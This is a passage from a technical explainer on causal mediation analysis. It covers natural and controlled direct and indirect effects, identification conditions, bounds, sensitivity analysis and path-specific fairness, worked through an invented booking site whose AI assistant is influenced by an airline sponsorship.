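The NIE counts the last part as indirect, while Pearl's version counts it as direct. If the interaction term were zero, both versions would give a direct effect of 0.1 and an indirect effect of 0.15, for a total of 0.25. Older linear methods of mediation analysis assume that there is no interaction, so people using them could refer to "the" indirect effect. Statisticians often treat the joint part as a nuisance, but Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that it can carry important clinical information. On the booking site it is informative because it is the part that either fix would remove.

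Pearl proves a theorem that explains how the pieces fit together. The total effect of moving from 0 to 1 equals the natural direct effect of that move minus the indirect effect, in Pearl's version, of the reverse move from 1 to 0:

total effect = NDE(0 → 1) − indirect effect(1 → 0)

For the reverse move, the deal stays in place and only the list returns to its no-deal state. The rate falls from 0.62 to 0.32, an effect of −0.30, so the total effect is 0.16 − (−0.30) = 0.46. The theorem also holds with the roles exchanged. The indirect effect of the forward move is 0.15 and the direct effect of the reverse move is 0.31 − 0.62 = −0.31, which again gives 0.15 − (−0.31) = 0.46. Adding and subtracting E[Y(1, M(0))] in the total effect and grouping the terms proves the first version.

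The NIE of 0.30 is Pearl's indirect effect for the reverse move, with its sign changed. In the later paper, Pearl objects to calling this the natural indirect effect. This definition makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect automatically, but the indirect effect no longer describes a change in the same direction as the other two. The objection is a good one when someone is deciding whether to introduce a treatment, but the reverse direction is the relevant one when the deal is already in place and someone is deciding what to remove.

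Pearl's example shows how far the two shares can diverge. A training programme raises students' pass rate by 0.46 (coincidentally, the same total as on the booking site) and also leads them to do more homework. The natural direct effect is 0.32, so 0.14, or about 30% of the total, depends on the programme increasing homework. But the same extra homework without the programme would raise the pass rate by only 0.035, about 8% of the total (Pearl gives 7%). Pearl describes the larger share as "owed to" mediation and the smaller as "explained by" it. A school that hoped to get the same results more cheaply by only encouraging homework would need the smaller figure.

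### Which effect answers which question

An operator that wants to reduce the sponsor's influence can change different parts of the site. The table shows what each change would do while the deal remains in force. The last column gives the difference sponsorship would still make after the change.

| Change to the site | Rate of recommendation with a sponsor | Sponsor's effect removed | Sponsor's effect left |
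|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Remove the sponsor field from the ranking program | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Remove the sponsor's line from the system prompt | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Remove both | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Never list the flight first | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Removing the sponsor field, which the ranking program uses to identify who has paid, eliminates the natural indirect effect and leaves the natural direct effect. Removing the line from the prompt eliminates the direct effect measured with the deal's list and leaves Pearl's indirect effect. Pearl considers a similar remedy for hiring. If a law stopped employers from asking about an applicant's sex, and they had no other way of knowing it, any remaining preference would be an indirect effect.

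The two removals would have almost the same effect, 0.30 and 0.31. These add up to more than the total of 0.46 because each removal eliminates the joint part. An operator that looked only at Pearl's indirect effect of 0.15 would greatly underestimate the effect of fixing the ranking program.

The controlled direct effect is the right measure for a rule that the flight must never come first, because the rule sets the mediator to the same value for everyone. Under this rule, the sponsor's effect is 0.10, compared with 0.16 after removing the sponsor field. Unlike removing the sponsor field, though, the rule also moves the flight down in the 20% of conversations where the program would have listed it first without payment.

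Naimi (2014) reviews objections to natural effects, including their reliance on cross-world counterfactuals and the ambiguity of what they imply for policy. These objections are serious when no one knows how to disable one route without disturbing another. Robins and Richardson discuss a case, modelled on Pearl's, in which the routes can be separated. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. If no unmeasured confounder links blood pressure and heart attacks, the rate of heart attacks among smokers who switched to nicotine-free cigarettes would be E[Y(1, M(0))]. The sponsor field and the line in the prompt are even easier to separate than nicotine and the other toxins, because an engineer can delete either one, so the natural effects for this site describe changes that somebody could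 make.

Assigning responsibility is harder. If an outside company runs the ranking program and the operator writes the prompt, the company could say that it is responsible for only 0.15, the amount its program would add if the operator had left the prompt alone. The operator could answer that 0.30 of the effect would vanish if the program ignored sponsors. Both statements are true. The operator could make the same kind of argument about its own line in the prompt, claiming 0.16 when its critics say 0.31. Splitting the joint part equally would give the company 0.225 and the operator 0.235, but that split is a rule for sharing blame, not a result estimated from the data. Reporting the three parts separately is more honest.

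The sponsoring airline's preference affects the recommendation through both routes, so the whole 0.46 is the airline's effect, whichever company is accountable for it.

### Effects that cancel

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl uses Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so it may cause some clots directly while preventing others. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) considers the case in which the two effects cancel exactly, so a trial that compared only the rates of thrombosis with and without the pill would find no difference.

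The same could happen on another booking site, again with invented figures. Suppose that its compliance team has programmed the ranking to push sponsors' flights down, while its marketing team adds a line to the prompt in their favour. Without a sponsor, the flight comes first in 70% of conversations, and the assistant recommends it at a rate of 0.10 when it is lower down and 0.40 when it is first. With a sponsor, the flight comes first in only 20% of conversations, but the rates of recommendation are 0.25 and 0.55. Then

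E[Y(0)] = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.31

E[Y(1)] = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.31

and the total effect is zero. The line in the prompt raises the rate by 0.15 at either position, and the lower listing reduces it by 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. There is no interaction here, so every way of dividing the effect gives the same answer.

On average the airline gains no recommendations from its deal with this site, but only because the compliance team's adjustment offsets the model's response to the sponsor's line. If someone removed the adjustment, the airline would immediately gain 15 percentage points, with no change to the model or the prompt. An auditor who had checked only the total effect would have had no warning of this.

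Shares of the total effect are not useful in such a case. They are undefined when the total is zero and become absurd when it is near zero. If the line raised the rate by 0.20 instead of 0.15, the total effect would be 0.05, and the prompt's "share" of it would be 400%.

Pearl's reason for caring about the pill's direct effect applies here too. The pill's total effect depends on how likely women are to become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other circumstances, whereas its direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship that carries over between populations. If a developer's model runs on hundreds of booking sites, each with its own ranking program, the total effect measured on one site may be a poor guide to the effect on another. The model's response to a sponsor's line is more likely to carry over if the developer measures it separately at each list position. With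 interaction, as on the original site, even the natural direct effect would change with the ranking program, because it averages the controlled direct effects over that program's lists.

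## When the effects can be recovered from data, and how confounding misleads

The booking figures so far describe what the assistant would do if someone set the deal and the list position by hand. An operator's logs are weaker evidence because they record only what the assistant did under whatever deal and list position happened to occur. Recovering the effects from the logs requires assumptions. Statisticians call an effect identified when the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it.

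Collecting more data doesn't make up for a missing assumption. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who scores answers with an automated judge that favours long ones, and who has no human scores for comparison. Judging more answers would make the developer's estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity.

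### The conditions

C stands for the features of a conversation that the analyst has recorded and the deal cannot have changed, such as the user's request. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among conversations with the same".

The treatment and the outcome must have no common cause outside C:

S ⊥ Y(s, m) | C

Apart from the deal's own effect, the assistant must be equally likely to recommend the flight in conversations with and without a deal. Frauen and colleagues give an example of how this fails. If a system sends its harder queries to a larger model, the logs can make the larger model look worse than the smaller one.

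The treatment and the mediator must have no common cause outside C either:

S ⊥ M(s) | C

This condition fails if an airline sponsors only the routes where its flights already top the list. If the site tosses a coin for each conversation, both conditions hold.

The coin toss does nothing to rule out a common cause of the mediator and the outcome:

M ⊥ Y(s, m) | S, C

Among conversations with the same deal status and the same recorded request, the flight's place on the list has to be as good as random. Experiments most often fail to guarantee this condition. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, discuss a study in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report attached more importance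 to public order and were, on average, less tolerant of the Klan. The researchers randomized which report each student watched, but not how much the student cared about public order. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, which would distort any estimate of how much concern for public order affected tolerance.

The logs must also have overlap, meaning that for every kind of request in C, each list position occurs at least sometimes under each deal setting. If the ranking program always put a sponsor's flight first, no logged conversation would combine the sponsor's line with a lower listing, but the natural direct effect depends on that combination for 80% of the conversations on the booking site.

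A further assumption, which *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls consistency, is that the recommendation in a conversation with S = s and M = m is Y(s, m). Imai and colleagues point out that this fails if the outcome depends on how the mediator got its value. Suppose the site puts a "promoted" badge on flights whose top place was paid for. A flight that comes first without payment has no badge, so the two kinds of first place are different treatments for the model.

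Some common causes of M and Y are a problem even when the analyst has recorded them. Suppose the deal lets a sponsor rewrite its flight's description, which both the ranking program and the assistant read. The deal then changes a variable that affects both M and Y. For Y(1, M(0)), the assistant has to read the sponsor's description while the list reflects the original one. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that the two versions of such a variable are usually correlated, because the same background factors shape both. A log contains only one version per conversation, so it can't show how the two are correlated.

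One way around this is to assume that the treatment's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator, an approach Imai and colleagues attribute to Robins. That assumption is false on the booking site, where the sponsor's line has more effect when the flight is first.

The last condition is cross-world independence:

Y(s, m) ⊥ M(s′) | C, even when s and s′ differ

It means that knowing where the flight would have been listed without a deal would not help predict what the assistant would recommend with a deal and the flight set at any given list position.

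### The mediation formula

The quantity that the logs never show directly is E[Y(1, M(0))], the rate of recommendation with the sponsor's line in the prompt and the no-deal list. With no C to worry about, the derivation takes three steps. The analyst first splits the average by the value that M(0) takes:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)

Cross-world independence makes the condition M(0) = m irrelevant to Y(1, m), so it drops out:

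= Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m)

The absence of confounding then allows the analyst to replace both potential quantities with observed ones:

= Σₘ E[Y | S = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | S = 0)

This is Pearl's mediation formula. The analyst can compute every term on the last line by counting cases in the logs, and overlap guarantees that there are cases to count. If confounders C were recorded, the analyst applies the formula separately for each value of C and averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is.

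On the booking site, the formula is the same calculation that gave 0.32 earlier, so the natural direct effect is again 0.16. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that the natural indirect effect is a product when the mediator has two values. Here it is the deal's effect on the list times the list's effect on the recommendation when there is a deal, which is (0.7 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30.

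Psychologists have long used a similar product, from a 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny. Their method fits two linear regressions and multiplies the coefficient for S → M by the coefficient for M → Y. Imai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this method gives the right answer if the treatment and the mediator do not interact. The two do interact on the booking site, where the method would give an indirect effect of about 0.235, a blend of the 0.30 measured with the deal in place and the 0.15 measured without it.

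Imai and colleagues state the conditions more compactly, under the name sequential ignorability. Along with overlap, they assume

{Y(s′, m), M(s)} ⊥ S | C

Y(s′, m) ⊥ M(s) | S = s, C

The first line treats S as if it were randomly assigned, and the second does the same for M once S is known. They rightly consider this easier to interpret than Pearl's version. But s′ may differ from s in the second line, so that line still contains the cross-world condition, even though it looks like an ordinary statement about random assignment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses the name "sequential ignorability" for a weaker pair of assumptions that omits the cross-world condition, so readers of a study that claims sequential ignorability should check which version it means.

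### Why no experiment can test the cross-world condition

Suppose an experimenter controls the booking site and tosses one coin to decide whether there is a deal and another to decide the list position. This gives the average of Y(s, m) for each of the four combinations. A separate experiment gives the distribution of M(0). Neither experiment gives both M(0) and Y(1, m) for the same conversation, because M(0) can be observed only without a deal and Y(1, m) only with one.

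One could build a second site where every such experiment has the same results but the effects are different. Suppose the airline flies an aircraft with extra legroom on half of all days. Without a deal, the ranking program takes account of legroom but the assistant does not. With a deal, payment determines the ranking and the sponsor's line tells the assistant to stress comfort, so only the assistant takes account of legroom.

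| | Ordinary seats | Extra legroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first without a deal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Recommended with a deal, when lower down | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Recommended with a deal, when first | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The averages match the original site's, and the remaining figures are the same on both sites. Legroom never affects both the list and the recommendation under the same setting, so it is not an ordinary confounder here, but it does link M(0) to Y(1, m). With ordinary seats, the flight would always be lower down without a deal, so the rate for Y(1, M(0)) is 0.1. With extra legroom, it is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.58. The average is 0.34, so the direct effect is 0.18 and the indirect effect is 0.28, whereas the formula gives 0.16 and 0.30.

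Andrews and Didelez imagine a medical case with the same structure, in which a gene slows people's walking by damaging their knees and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Replacing the knee ends the gene's effect on walking, and without surgery there is no scar. The gene therefore affects both how fast someone would walk without surgery and their quality of life after it, although neither group in a trial would show confounding.

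An analyst who knew about the legroom could apply the formula separately to each aircraft and get 0.34. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) develops this kind of approach, writing the cross-world quantity as a mixture of ordinary controlled averages, one for each value of a marker that exists before treatment. It is hard to know which marker to record.

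Researchers have long disputed whether to accept the condition without a test, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the field as roughly divided into sceptics and advocates. Pearl's models assume that each variable depends on its causes and on random noise that is independent of the noise in every other variable, which implies cross-world independence. Robins's models assume independence only within a single setting of the treatment, so they don't imply it. Both camps draw the same graph, S → M → Y with S → Y, so the graph can't settle the dispute. *A First Course in Causal Inference* remarks that "a strict Popperian statistician would view mediation analysis as metaphysics", because no observation could falsify a claim about Y(1, M(0)). This objection is too strong for software, because an engineer can sometimes return a program to the same state and run it again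 under the other setting.

### Two effects where there are none

In the legroom example the formula was wrong by 0.02, but an ordinary confounder can cause a much larger error. On a third invented site, the assistant ignores the order of the list and the system prompt contains no sponsor's line, so the deal changes only the list. The sponsor's flight leaves in the morning. Half the users want a morning departure, and both the ranking program and the assistant respond to that preference.

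| | Any departure time | Morning departure |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first without a deal | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Listed first with a deal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Recommended, with or without a deal, at any list position | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The direct and indirect effects are both zero. The site tosses a coin to decide whether a deal is in force, but its logs leave out the departure time. With 1,000 conversations under each setting, the analyst would see this:

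| | Conversations | Recommendations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, lower down | 700 | 290 | 0.414 |
| No deal, first | 300 | 210 | 0.700 |
| Deal, lower down | 300 | 90 | 0.300 |
| Deal, first | 700 | 410 | 0.586 |

There are 500 recommendations under each setting, so the estimated total effect is zero, which is correct. The mediation formula gives

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.7 × 0.300 + 0.3 × 0.586 = 0.386

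NDE = 0.386 − 0.500 = −0.114

NIE = 0.500 − 0.386 = +0.114

The analyst would conclude that the assistant resists sponsors and that the ranking program cancels out its resistance. This explanation is believable, and it resembles the example of the compliance and marketing teams, whose opposing effects were real. An operator who believed it might remove the sponsor field from the ranking program, expecting the sponsor's recommendations to fall by 11 percentage points, but they would not fall.

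The error comes from comparing conversations at the same list position, which undoes the balance the coin toss created between conversations with and without a deal. Without a deal, the flight rarely comes first unless the user wants to leave in the morning, so morning travellers make up 83% of the conversations in which it comes first. With a deal, it often comes first for other users too, so their share is only 64%. When the flight is lower in the list, morning travellers make up 36% of conversations without a deal and 17% of those with one. At either position, the deal conversations contain a smaller share of morning travellers, who were likely to get the recommendation anyway.

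If the logs included the departure time, the recommendation rate would be 0.2 in all four cells for one type of user and 0.8 in all four for the other. The formula would then give zero for both effects.

### Confounders in AI systems

Many of the parties with an interest in an AI system want similar things for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, an airline that sells expensive, comfortable seats is likely to sponsor a site whose users already like comfort. Sites with such sponsors would then tend to recommend comfortable flights more often, even if every assistant ignored its sponsor. An analyst could compare sites whose users have similar tastes, but only if some of those sites have no such sponsor.

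Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much this sort of correlation can harm a reward model. They used answers with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated verdicts from a known rule that gave instruction-following three times the weight. The reward models were trained on the text and the verdicts but not the scores. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the reward model predicted 69.3% of verdicts on new examples of the same kind, and 64.5% on examples where the qualities were negatively correlated. When the training correlation was 0.6, which is realistic given that the full dataset's is 0.63, accuracy was 67.8% on new examples of the same kind and 59.7% on the negatively correlated ones. The correlation therefore lowered accuracy on familiar examples by only 1.5 percentage points, even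 though the model had learned less well which quality the verdicts rewarded.

Raters can also cause confounding when they write the prompts as well as judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and prefer the jargon. Other users ask simpler questions and see simpler answers. The data would then make it look as if people in general like jargon on obscure topics, when it is the experts asking about those topics who like it.

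To test the consequences of confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a well-known dataset in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. The helpfulness raters had mostly asked for assistance, while the harmlessness raters had tried to provoke harmful replies. They also used artificial verdicts, added later by other researchers, that applied each group's standard to the other group's prompts. This let them vary how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time, which means no confounding, to always. They gave the reward models each rater's objective and tested their predictions on mismatched cases, such as what a rater who cared about helpfulness would choose after a provocative prompt.

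When objective and prompt type always matched in training, all three model designs scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the match in training weakened. Giving each objective its own output also improved accuracy, and adding a penalty for internal representations that revealed the objective improved it further. No design could make up for training data with no mismatched cases at all, which is a failure of overlap. The experiment was also easier than real life in one respect, because a company's logs seldom record what a rater was trying to achieve.

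Two groups of raters may appear to have different influence on a model only because they judged different things. If only the harmlessness raters saw dangerous requests, we can't tell from the data how the model would have treated those requests under the helpfulness raters' standard.

Text that shaped both the raters and the model is an even harder confounder to remove, because a developer can randomise which ratings go into training but not what the raters read as children. People who grew up reading newspapers, encyclopaedias and web forums bring attitudes from them to their ratings, and the model learned from much of the same material before anyone rated its answers. Agreement between raters and model could therefore come from the ratings or from the shared reading, and the similarity scores that Santurkar and colleagues computed can't separate the two.

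Verdicts may also fail to express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent ratings leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions may shift what they reward, and that the reward model may learn this shift. This would be measurement error if it affected all answers equally, but it would become confounding if, say, a contractor gave the most disturbing material to its most tired staff.

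### Adjusting for text

Departure time is easy to adjust for once someone has recorded it. When the treatment or the confounder is text, hardly any value occurs twice, so we can rarely find two conversations with the same C to compare. The usual remedy is to turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) or a few features such as topic, tone and length. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the features must include everything about the text that affects the verdict, and every combination of features must occur in the data. These requirements are hard to meet together, because each extra feature makes it less likely that every combination occurs.

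Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, adjusted for a suspected confounder in a mediation analysis of two small language models. The treatment was the prompt, the mediator was the activity of one component inside the model, and the outcome was whether the reply was toxic. They suspected that topic was a confounder, since some topics attract toxic language and also activate particular components. They used embeddings to sort the prompts into three topic clusters, then weighted the examples so that topic and prompt were no longer correlated. They kept the weights as even as possible so that a few examples would not dominate. After this adjustment, responsibility for toxic replies was spread over more components than before.

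Fotouhi and colleagues' result is a useful warning about unadjusted analyses, but three clusters are a crude measure of topic. The prompt completely determines the component's activity, so there is strictly no overlap. They reduced the embeddings and activities to 25 dimensions each to make similar values more common, which lessens the problem without removing it. The prompt is also a language model's only input, so topic can affect the reply only through the prompt's words. Topic therefore confounds the analysis only when the treatment is a feature or compressed version of the prompt, rather than the whole text.

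Researchers who can generate the text themselves can avoid much of this confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend showing raters pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. Such pairs are hard to write because shortening an answer, for example, usually also makes it less complete.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who doubts one of the conditions can drop it and work out the smallest and largest effects that remain possible, which are called bounds. A larger sample narrows a confidence interval, but the bounds would be just as far apart with unlimited data.

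Without cross-world independence, the original booking site's data give only a range for E[Y(1, M(0))]. The flight would be listed lower down without a deal in 80% of conversations, and the assistant with the sponsor's line would recommend it from that position in 20%. The share of conversations in which both are true can't exceed 0.2, the smaller figure, or fall below 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. The corresponding share for a first-place listing is also between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two puts E[Y(1, M(0))] between 0 and 0.40, while the formula gives 0.32.

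The limits are wider if the analyst assumes only that the deal was assigned by coin toss and allows for hidden causes that affect both list position and recommendation. With a deal, the flight is below first place and not recommended in 24% of conversations. The no-deal list would put it first in only 20%, so in at least 4% it would stay below first place and still not be recommended. The upper limit is therefore 0.96.

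| Assumptions | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| All the conditions | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| All except cross-world independence | −0.16 to 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.62 |
| Only the coin toss for the deal | −0.16 to 0.80 | −0.34 to 0.62 |

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a single mediator, the limits based only on randomisation are never narrower than those obtained by dropping only the cross-world condition. In this example, the middle row still shows that the ranking program increases the sponsor's recommendations by at least 0.22 when the line is in the prompt, but it does not determine even the sign of the direct effect.

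Bounds can be less informative with real data. In a medical application in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), dropping the cross-world condition left bounds wide enough to include an indirect effect of zero. But bounds also allow for very implausible possibilities. For the direct effect on the booking site to be −0.16, the assistant would have to recommend a top-listed flight only in conversations where the ranking program would otherwise have put it lower down.

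Sensitivity analysis takes a middle course by asking how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Consider the analyst who found a direct effect of −0.114 on the site with the unrecorded departure times. Suppose the analyst suspects two equally common types of user, and guesses correctly how each type affects the list. What remains unknown is the gap between the types in how often the assistant recommends the flight. If this gap is the same in every cell of the logs, the corrected direct effect is −0.114 + 0.19 × gap:

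| Gap between the two types of user | Corrected direct effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.114 |
| 0.2 | −0.076 |
| 0.4 | −0.038 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.038 |

The analyst doesn't know that the true gap is 0.6, but can see that a gap of this size would remove the effect and a larger one would reverse it. Imai and colleagues developed a version of this analysis for linear models, with free software. They consider the analysis essential because even a randomised experiment can't test their assumptions directly. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) provides limits for when the analyst has only a rough idea of the confounder's strength.

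Judging whether a gap of 0.6 is plausible takes knowledge of the site, which the calculation does not provide. In this example, the operator could check with little effort by asking a few hundred users when they want to leave and comparing how often the assistant recommends the flight to each group.

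## Path-specific effects: one source, several routes

An airline's money can reach a recommendation by more than the two routes considered so far. Suppose the booking site keeps a profile of each user, L, built from past clicks. A sponsor gets banners across the site, some users click on them, and their profiles begin to show a taste for that airline's flights. Both the ranking program and the assistant read the profile, so the deal now has four routes to the recommendation:

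- S → Y, the sponsor's line in the system prompt
- S → M → Y, the sponsor field in the ranking program
- S → L → Y, the altered profile as the assistant reads it
- S → L → M → Y, the altered profile as the ranking program reads it

A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that travels along a chosen set of these routes.

### Switching arrows on and off

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) builds on a definition that Pearl gave in 2001. The analyst marks each arrow in the graph as on or off, sets S to 1, and works out the variables in order from the treatment to the outcome. Each variable is calculated from the variables with arrows into it, using their current values where the arrow is on and the values they would have had with S = 0 where it is off. The path-specific effect is the average outcome calculated this way, minus the average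 outcome with S = 0 throughout.

Natural effects are the simplest path-specific effects. In the original graph, which had no profile, switching on only S → Y gives Y(1, M(0)), and the effect is the natural direct effect, 0.16. Switching on every edge except S → Y gives Y(0, M(1)), and the effect is Pearl's version of the indirect effect, 0.15.

With the profile included, the list position is M(s, l) and the recommendation is Y(s, l, m). To isolate the sponsor field, the analyst switches on S → M and M → Y. The ranking program then ranks items as if there were a deal, but uses the profile the user would have had without one. The analyst averages the outcome Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))).

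### A profile with two values at once

The same method fails for S → L → M → Y, because the ranking program has to read the profile as altered by the deal, L(1), while the assistant reads the unaltered profile, L(0). Avin and colleagues call a variable like L a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then changes it. In the graph, a variable is a recanting witness if a switched-on route runs to it from the treatment, and both a switched-on route and a switched-off route run from it to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that no set of experiments can recover the effect when the graph contains such a variable. If it contains none, and there are no hidden common causes, experiments are enough.

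*Graphical models for mediation analysis* gives an equivalent rule that is easier to apply: each arrow leaving the treatment can carry only one setting. Both profile routes begin with the arrow S → L, so they must be on or off together.

| Routes switched on | Outcome to average | Can experiments recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's line in the prompt | Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))) | Yes |
| Sponsor field in the ranking program | Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) | Yes |
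| Profile, as the assistant reads it | Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0))) | No |
| Profile, as the ranking program reads it | Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1))) | No |
| Profile, as both read it | Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(1))) | Yes |

Avin and colleagues give a medical example in which one drug has both kinds of route. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Experiments can show how much AZT affects survival by leading patients to take painkillers, because in the example's graph a headache affects survival only through the painkillers. They can't show the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia also kills people directly. Isolating the antibiotic route would require the same patient to have pneumonia when it affects the doctor's treatment but not when it affects the lungs.

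Two hypothetical booking sites show why experiments fail. On both, half of all profiles have L = 1 and half have L = 0, whether or not there is a deal. The ranking program copies the profile, so M = L, and the assistant recommends the sponsor's flight exactly when M equals the L it reads. The deal changes nobody's profile on the steady site, so L(1) = L(0), but reverses everybody's on the flipping site, so L(1) = 1 − L(0).

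Switching the deal on or off gives the same results on both sites. Half the profiles are 1, the list position matches the profile, and every user gets the recommendation. If the experimenter fixes the list position, it matches the profile half the time, so the recommendation rate is 0.5. Fixing the profile gives a rate of 1, because the list follows it, and fixing both gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Adding a deal to any of these experiments doesn't change the results. The sites differ only in how L(0) and L(1) are paired within a conversation, and no experiment can observe both values in the same conversation.

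For the effect through the ranking program's reading of the profile, the ranking program reads L(1) and the assistant reads L(0). On the steady site these are equal, so the assistant recommends the flight, as it would without a deal, and the effect is 0. On the flipping site they always differ, so the assistant never recommends the flight, and the effect is −1. The same experimental results are therefore compatible with both no effect and the largest possible negative effect. Avin and colleagues use a less extreme pair of models in their proof, where the probability in question is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

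This problem is harder than cross-world independence, which Pearl's assumption of independent noise guarantees. L(0) and L(1) are two values of one variable with the same noise, so that assumption does not determine how they are paired. The pairing does not matter if the outcome is linear and the profile and the list do not interact, as Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. If they do interact, versions of the effects that use random draws can still be estimated, but they can have the opposite sign to the original effects.

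Controlling the software solves only part of the problem. An engineer can give one profile to the ranking program and another to the assistant, but still has to know which profiles the same user would have with and without the deal. If the deal changed profiles only through a rule in the site's code, the engineer could compute both from the same clicks. But if it changed them by showing people banners for six months, the missing profile depends on clicks the user never made.

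The practical fallback is to measure the two profile routes together. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, suggest bundling routes this way when the data cannot isolate an effect, provided that all the routes change the outcome in the same direction. The bundle's effect is then at least as large as that of the route in question. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting an arrow from the graph to make the formula work, which they call "redefining success". An outside auditor may not see the profiles. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) extends the analysis to an unrecorded witness, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) extends it to cases with unmeasured confounders as well as a witness. Both deal with the route that avoids the witness, here the sponsor field, so neither lets an auditor separate the two profile routes.

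### Permitted and forbidden routes

Nabi and Shpitser needed path-specific effects to define discrimination. Pearl's hiring example had one forbidden route, the direct one from an applicant's sex to the decision. Nabi and Shpitser consider a construction firm where sex also affects how many children applicants have and how they score on a strength test. They regard a penalty for having children as discriminatory even though it is indirect, but accept the strength test because the job is physical. For an accountancy job, the route through the same test would be forbidden. They define a decision as discriminatory if the sensitive feature affects it along the forbidden routes, and say that which routes are forbidden is "a domain specific issue".

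They then train a model while holding the forbidden effect close to zero. In one experiment, they used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. They treated the route from race through prior convictions as permitted and the direct route as forbidden. Without any constraint, changing a defendant's race from Caucasian to African-American multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%. The loss of accuracy from the constraint looks small, but the result depends on accepting prior convictions as a fair route, which Nabi and Shpitser assume for illustration. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the unfairness passes through the permitted route, and the constraint does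 not remove it.

Deciding which routes to forbid is harder still in the child-abuse hotline example from *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019). Hotline staff decide which calls justify a visit from a caseworker. A family's race must not affect that decision directly, but it may perhaps affect it through circumstances that really do predict abuse. For the later decision to separate a child from the family, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser forbid even the route through the hotline's own decision. They expect that choosing the routes will need input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public.

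*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which routes are admissible. That is a weakness if the institution is itself under examination. The booking site might permit the profile routes, arguing that users chose to click on the banners, and forbid only the line in the prompt. A consumer group might forbid everything except a labelled advertisement. They disagree about what sponsors should be allowed to buy, and no estimate will resolve that. For mathematical reasons, some compromises would also be impossible to check. If the two sides agreed that the assistant may use an altered profile and the ranking program may not, no experiment could measure the size of the forbidden effect.

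A user would also want the assistant to keep the legitimate influences when it removes the forbidden one. An assistant that recommended flights at random would remove the sponsor's influence, but also the user's. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) requires a fair predictor to remove the forbidden influence and keep the legitimate ones at full strength. It gives a condition for when both are possible, and a way to trade one off against the other when they are not.

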